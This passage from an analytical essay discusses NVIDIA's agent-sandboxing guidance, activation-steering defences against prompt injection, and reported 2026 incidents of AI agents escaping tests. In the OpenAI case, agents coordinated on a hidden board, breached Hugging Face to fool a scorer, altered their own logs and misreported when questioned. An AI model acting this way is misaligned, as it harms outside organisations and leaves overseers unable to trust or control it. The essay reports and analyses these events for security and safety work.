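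NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these rules. An agent's own software can inspect a command before it runs but can't monitor what the resulting program does. An attacker can therefore use an approved command to start a forbidden one. A rule in the operating system applies to every program in the sandbox, however it started.

The guidance is also meant to reduce how often an agent asks for permission, because people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. Ordinary work inside the project folder needs no approval, and some actions stay forbidden even if the user agrees to them. Any other exception needs a new approval each time. If a user approves a change to a startup file for a good reason and the software saves that approval, an attacker can use it later.

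These controls would have stopped the GitHub attack as Lynch and Harang staged it, but a more careful attacker might still get around them. A coding agent usually needs access to GitHub, so the attacker could keep the script there, and an agent with permission to post on GitHub could publish a company's secrets on an approved site. NVIDIA partly addresses this by also recommending that the agent get only the passwords and keys its current task needs, preferably as short-lived tokens. It also recommends running the agent in a full virtual machine, since many sandboxes share the host operating system's kernel, and a flaw in the kernel would let an attacker escape.

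The guidance leaves out harm from inaccurate or manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. If an agent writes a subtle flaw into a company's product, even a working sandbox won't stop the flaw from reaching customers.

Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* passes the advice on to the college's developers. In July 2026 the red team gave much of the same advice for office agents in NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*. NVIDIA has also built sandboxing into a product, the Open Agent Safety Platform. The company says the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face attack, Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia launches security platform to keep AI agents from going rogue*.

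### NXDirection and the attacks that still succeed

Harang's rules put most of the protection outside the model. His colleague Tamas Voros has worked on NXDirection, a 2026 defence that uses the model's internal activity to counter injections.

*CounterSteer* (2026), a closely related defence from another team, shows how such methods work. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers as it processes text, and certain patterns in those numbers are associated with certain kinds of behaviour. *CounterSteer* uses 24 examples to find a direction in the numbers that is linked to injections, then adjusts the model's activity along it at three layers. This avoids the need for a list of forbidden phrases. However, the defence requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model over the internet would have to rely on the provider to install it.

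A summary of the NXDirection work reports that the share of successful attacks fell from 38.1% to 0.1% on BIPIA, a benchmark that plants instructions in material such as emails and web pages. On AgentDojo, where agents use tools for tasks such as banking and email, it fell from 28.4% to 3.7%. A larger share of attacks still succeeded on AgentDojo, which is closer to the systems that Harang worries about.

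How much that matters depends on how often an attacker can try. If every attempt had an independent 3.7% chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 98% of the time. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, the attacker would still succeed nearly 10% of the time. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and an attack that fails once may fail every time. But real attackers also learn from their failures, whereas a benchmark usually runs a fixed set of attacks. In Gray Swan's contest, people kept breaking the models at a roughly constant rate for all three weeks. Ye and colleagues note that human red teams routinely get near-perfect success rates against models with extensive safety training.

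Testing a defence against attackers who adapt to it is difficult. In all 16 test cases on a second model, the defence in *CounterSteer* withstood an attack that the researchers had tuned to beat it. They did not count this as evidence of robustness, because with so few cases the true failure rate could be as high as about 21%, and the tuning had barely made the attack more effective.

The rule "assume prompt injection" still applies despite these results, because its purpose is to design systems so that one successful injection isn't a disaster, even if most injections fail. An agent that can pay invoices still needs a spending limit and a person to approve large payments, even if its model resists 96% of attacks. NXDirection could be most valuable for applications such as email assistants, where Harang's other methods aren't enough and reducing the number of successful injections may be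 the best anyone can do.

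## December 2024 to late 2026: escaping models, hype and catastrophic risk

Most of Harang's technical advice is about people who attack AI systems. He has said much less about systems that might do serious harm without an attacker, and readers have to infer much of his view from the few posts that mention them.

### Short posts on a large subject

Harang's motto is "Safe AI starts with Secure AI". One argument for it is that whoever hijacks a system decides what it does, however carefully its developers trained it. Safety therefore requires security. The argument doesn't show that security is enough, and the word "starts" suggests that he doesn't think it is.

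In December 2024 Harang wrote about models "pretending to escape". He may have been thinking of experiments published that month by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Some models read that their developers planned to replace them, then tried to copy what looked like their own weights to another server. "Pretending" is a reasonable word for the outcome, because the files were fake and nothing could have escaped, but it fits the attempt less well unless the models had worked out that the server wasn't real.

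In May 2025 Harang admitted he had been "miscalibrated" about attachment to chatbots, presumably because he had expected less of it. This kind of harm doesn't require a break-in, so a threat model built around attackers wouldn't predict it and a sandbox wouldn't reduce it.

His posts in 2026 were mostly closer to his usual subjects. He wrote about old attacks that people present as novel threats, and about removing tools from agents, a simple application of least privilege. He also wrote about what it means to understand a model. His impatience with hype doesn't seem to come from a low opinion of the technology, since he has praised current models. He doesn't seem to have said how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

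### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In 2026, agents escaped their test environments. The best-documented case began at OpenAI, during a test of how well its models could break into software. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from doing risky cyber work. The agents had no direct internet access and could reach only an internal service for installing software packages.

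According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs had been leaving each other notes on that service since May, and had also found a way through it to the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. When the service broke down in early July, the people who handled the outage didn't understand what the notes meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes, and testing resumed.

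By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and took some private data. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI first found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

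The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. By then they could already produce the answers without solving the tasks, but their reasoning showed concern that the scorer would detect this. Some also altered the records of their own actions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, investigated independently and counted about 1,200 agents on the board and 700 that joined the attack.

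It was all for nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check that the agents were trying to get around.

OpenAI blames both its own safeguards and the models, which it says were misaligned. It traces part of the problem to reward hacking, where a model learns to earn a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. More elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and training then reinforced it. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". In August it said its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold.

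### Tests that pointed at real companies

Models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also reached real organisations during tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. These cases had a more mundane cause. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company had invented a business for the models to attack without realising that its name matched a real web domain, and had left internet access on by mistake. The models' instructions gave the correct addresses inside the simulation, and nearly all runs stayed there, but in a handful a model targeted the real site instead.

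Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the model stopped each time after recognising that the company was real. Google confirmed the incidents only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. It had not disclosed them earlier because it considered them a case of mistaken identity, not misalignment. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, as saying that the model "acted appropriately".

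Anthropic gave a similar explanation for its own models' behavior. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached outside systems, about one in 23,500. ComplexDiscovery reports that Anthropic attributed this to an operational failure, not a failure of alignment. Meta also blamed Irregular's configuration, in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

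Another case fits neither pattern. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It told them which simulated networks to attack but not how they could use the open internet. The institute later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) says that in one of those two, the model registered accounts with outside providers while looking for a way into the simulated network. The institute noticed after three days, then contained the activity within about an hour.

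Harang reposted a message that blamed a faulty test setup. That explanation is right for the Irregular tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular's insistence that there had been no "sandbox escape". The explanation is only partly right for the British test, where the internet access was deliberate and the vague instructions were the mistake. It would be wrong for the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI ran the test itself, had not given the agents internet access, and lost control of them through a flaw unknown to the maker of the package service. Harang may have meant to endorse the message only for the cases it fits.

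### Whether better containment would have been enough

The best reason to treat all of these incidents as security failures is that an agent can act only through the access it has or can get. If Irregular had cut the internet connection, its tests would have harmed nobody. That simple fix fits Harang's October 2026 comment, made about a test involving the AI company Cohere, that "Simple solutions still work".

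Even at OpenAI, a lot of what went wrong would be familiar to any security team. People saw a warning sign in May and didn't tell those who needed to know. OpenAI also didn't run its software for monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

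Harang's rules also cover more of the agents' behaviour than one might expect. At one point an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. That looks very much like indirect prompt injection, except that the untrusted text came from another agent and not from a human attacker. An engineer who assumed prompt injection would have treated everything on the board as hostile. (This is an inference from Harang's published advice. He doesn't seem to have analysed the episode himself.)

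But access doesn't explain why some agents attacked and others didn't. Several agents found the same message board and had the same opportunities, but refused to take part. One reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical" and left. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Some of that software may restrict what a model can do, so a change in inclination may not account for the whole drop, but it's hard to see how a drop that large could involve no change in inclination.

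In another example, Gemini had access it should not have had, but by Google's account it stopped when it found that its target was real. Some of OpenAI's agents noted that they were attacking an outside company and carried on. The two tests differed too much to compare the models cleanly, since OpenAI's agents worked in a large group and had far more time to reason. But the difference in harm came partly from what the models did after containment failed.

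Models from more than one company behave this way. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the UK AI Security Institute tested sometimes cheated on its cyber evaluations, taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards. Most of this cheating presumably harmed nobody. Irregular says that its own incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, though that rate is less reassuring when a company runs thousands of simulations before each release.

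The more serious difficulty is that isolation has to hold against whatever it contains. OpenAI's setup for the Hugging Face test was already close to the first control that NVIDIA calls mandatory for coding agents, blocking all network connections except approved ones. The agents escaped through the approved connection, which led to a package service. Engineers can isolate that service too, and OpenAI has since done more of this, but each added service is more software that may have unknown flaws.

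Models are also getting better at finding those flaws. When OpenAI first disclosed the attack, it cited the UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain long, multi-step attacks. In its August account, OpenAI added that its next models, the Astra class, might have critical cyber capabilities. It also expected many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to soon match those that attacked Hugging Face.

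Tests of this kind are limited as evidence about containment, because breaking into a simulated network is a different problem from escaping a small, monitored sandbox. A sandbox can offer an attacker far less to work with, and its owner can switch it off. So the trend doesn't show that containment is hopeless, but it does make it risky to assume that a sandbox that held one model will hold the next. Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind, but it similarly concedes that this may stop being true as models get stronger.

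Taking tools away, as in Harang's 2026 post, avoids much of this problem because an agent can't misuse tools it doesn't have, but the agent may no longer be able to do its job. Irregular argues that some cyber tests need internet access to be realistic, since real attackers have it. A business that wants an agent to maintain its servers faces the same trade-off, and will probably accept more risk than a testing laboratory should.

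Restrictions inside the model can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face was under attack, it tried to use a leading laboratory's model to defend itself, but the model's guardrails on cyber work obstructed its team. Fortune (2026) reports that it turned to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This supports Harang's doubts about guardrails as security tools, but it has little bearing on alignment, since a well-aligned model would presumably have helped the defenders.

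### Disagreements about facts and about priorities

Better evidence could settle some of the factual parts of the dispute between Harang's approach and Bengio's. People can test whether isolation holds against each new model, whether monitors catch an attack in time, and whether training makes agents stop at a boundary they have noticed. Bengio's claim that better sandboxes wouldn't solve the problem would look weaker if isolation kept working as models improved. If agents kept escaping well-built sandboxes, it would be hard to go on treating their inclinations as a side issue.

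Other parts of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Even if Harang accepted Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, he could still think his time was best spent on agents that companies are deploying this year, because he knows how to fix those and may not know how to align a superintelligence. Someone else with the same estimate might think every capable engineer should drop such work. They would disagree about what a person with particular skills ought to do.

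OpenAI called its agents' conduct misaligned, while Google and Anthropic rejected that label for theirs. The incidents were different, so all three companies may be right. But Google's stated reason for not telling the public was that the conduct wasn't misaligned. A company that breaks into somebody else's systems should probably disclose it whatever the cause, and ordinary security practice is a better guide to disclosure than arguments about what the AI intended.

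### NVIDIA's interest in the answer

Harang has praised the Open Agent Safety Platform, a product from his employer, NVIDIA, that includes sandboxing for agents. NVIDIA says the platform could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. That's possible, but the general case for sandboxes isn't enough to support the claim, because OpenAI had a sandbox. NVIDIA would have to show that its platform would have contained agents that had found an unknown flaw in a service they were allowed to use, or at least would have raised the alarm early enough. A convincing test would put comparably capable agents inside the platform and see whether they can escape.

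The company has a stake in the answer. It makes much of its money from chips that run AI, so it gains if customers believe they can deploy agents safely, and gains more if they use its software to do so. Its business would suffer badly if people believed AI was too dangerous to build.

This is a reason to check NVIDIA's claims about the platform and to give Harang's praise of it less weight than an outsider's, but it's a poor reason to dismiss his broader view. He was putting fixed rules around unreliable models at Sophos, years before he joined NVIDIA, and he recommended sandboxes in 2024, before the company had this product to promote. Many of the flaws that prompted that advice are public, so engineers elsewhere can check them.

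Google and Anthropic also had reason to prefer blaming an operational mistake over a misaligned model. OpenAI's admission that its models were misaligned is more persuasive because it was embarrassing, although a "warning shot" also advertises how capable the models are.

### Others who put security first

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, also ranks security above safety, but for different reasons. In *Why Security Comes First*, he argues that AI companies have weaker incentives to get security right than safety. He also thinks some safety research can wait until AI can do it, since a reasonably safe model could help make its successor safer. Secure chips and data centres, however, take years to build, and he thinks models can do little to speed that up. He is reluctant to delay safety work and would prefer that companies work on both.

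This sounds like Harang's motto partly because he and Brundage use similar words for different problems. Brundage is mainly concerned with how well AI companies protect themselves. Harang's published work is mostly about applications that attackers can manipulate, often at companies that have never trained a model. A laboratory could guard its weights perfectly and still sell an assistant that leaks customers' email. Some people who work on application security worry that "AI security" is coming to mean only the protection of AI companies, especially stopping China from stealing American models. Harang would probably share that worry, given his work, though this is a guess.

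The Hugging Face incident brings the two meanings closer together. OpenAI's agents took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, so a company guarding its models now also has to defend against some of them. Irregular notes that most systems are built to keep outsiders out, and that available tools do little to protect third parties from a capable automated insider.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are perhaps closer to Harang in temperament. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Harang's advice to assume that an attack will succeed, and to limit the damage in advance, applies a similar idea to a single piece of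 software. The resemblance is again an inference, and their programme is much wider than his and includes institutional reform. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, which Benton fears could put progress beyond anyone's control. Harang doesn't seem to have addressed that prospect.
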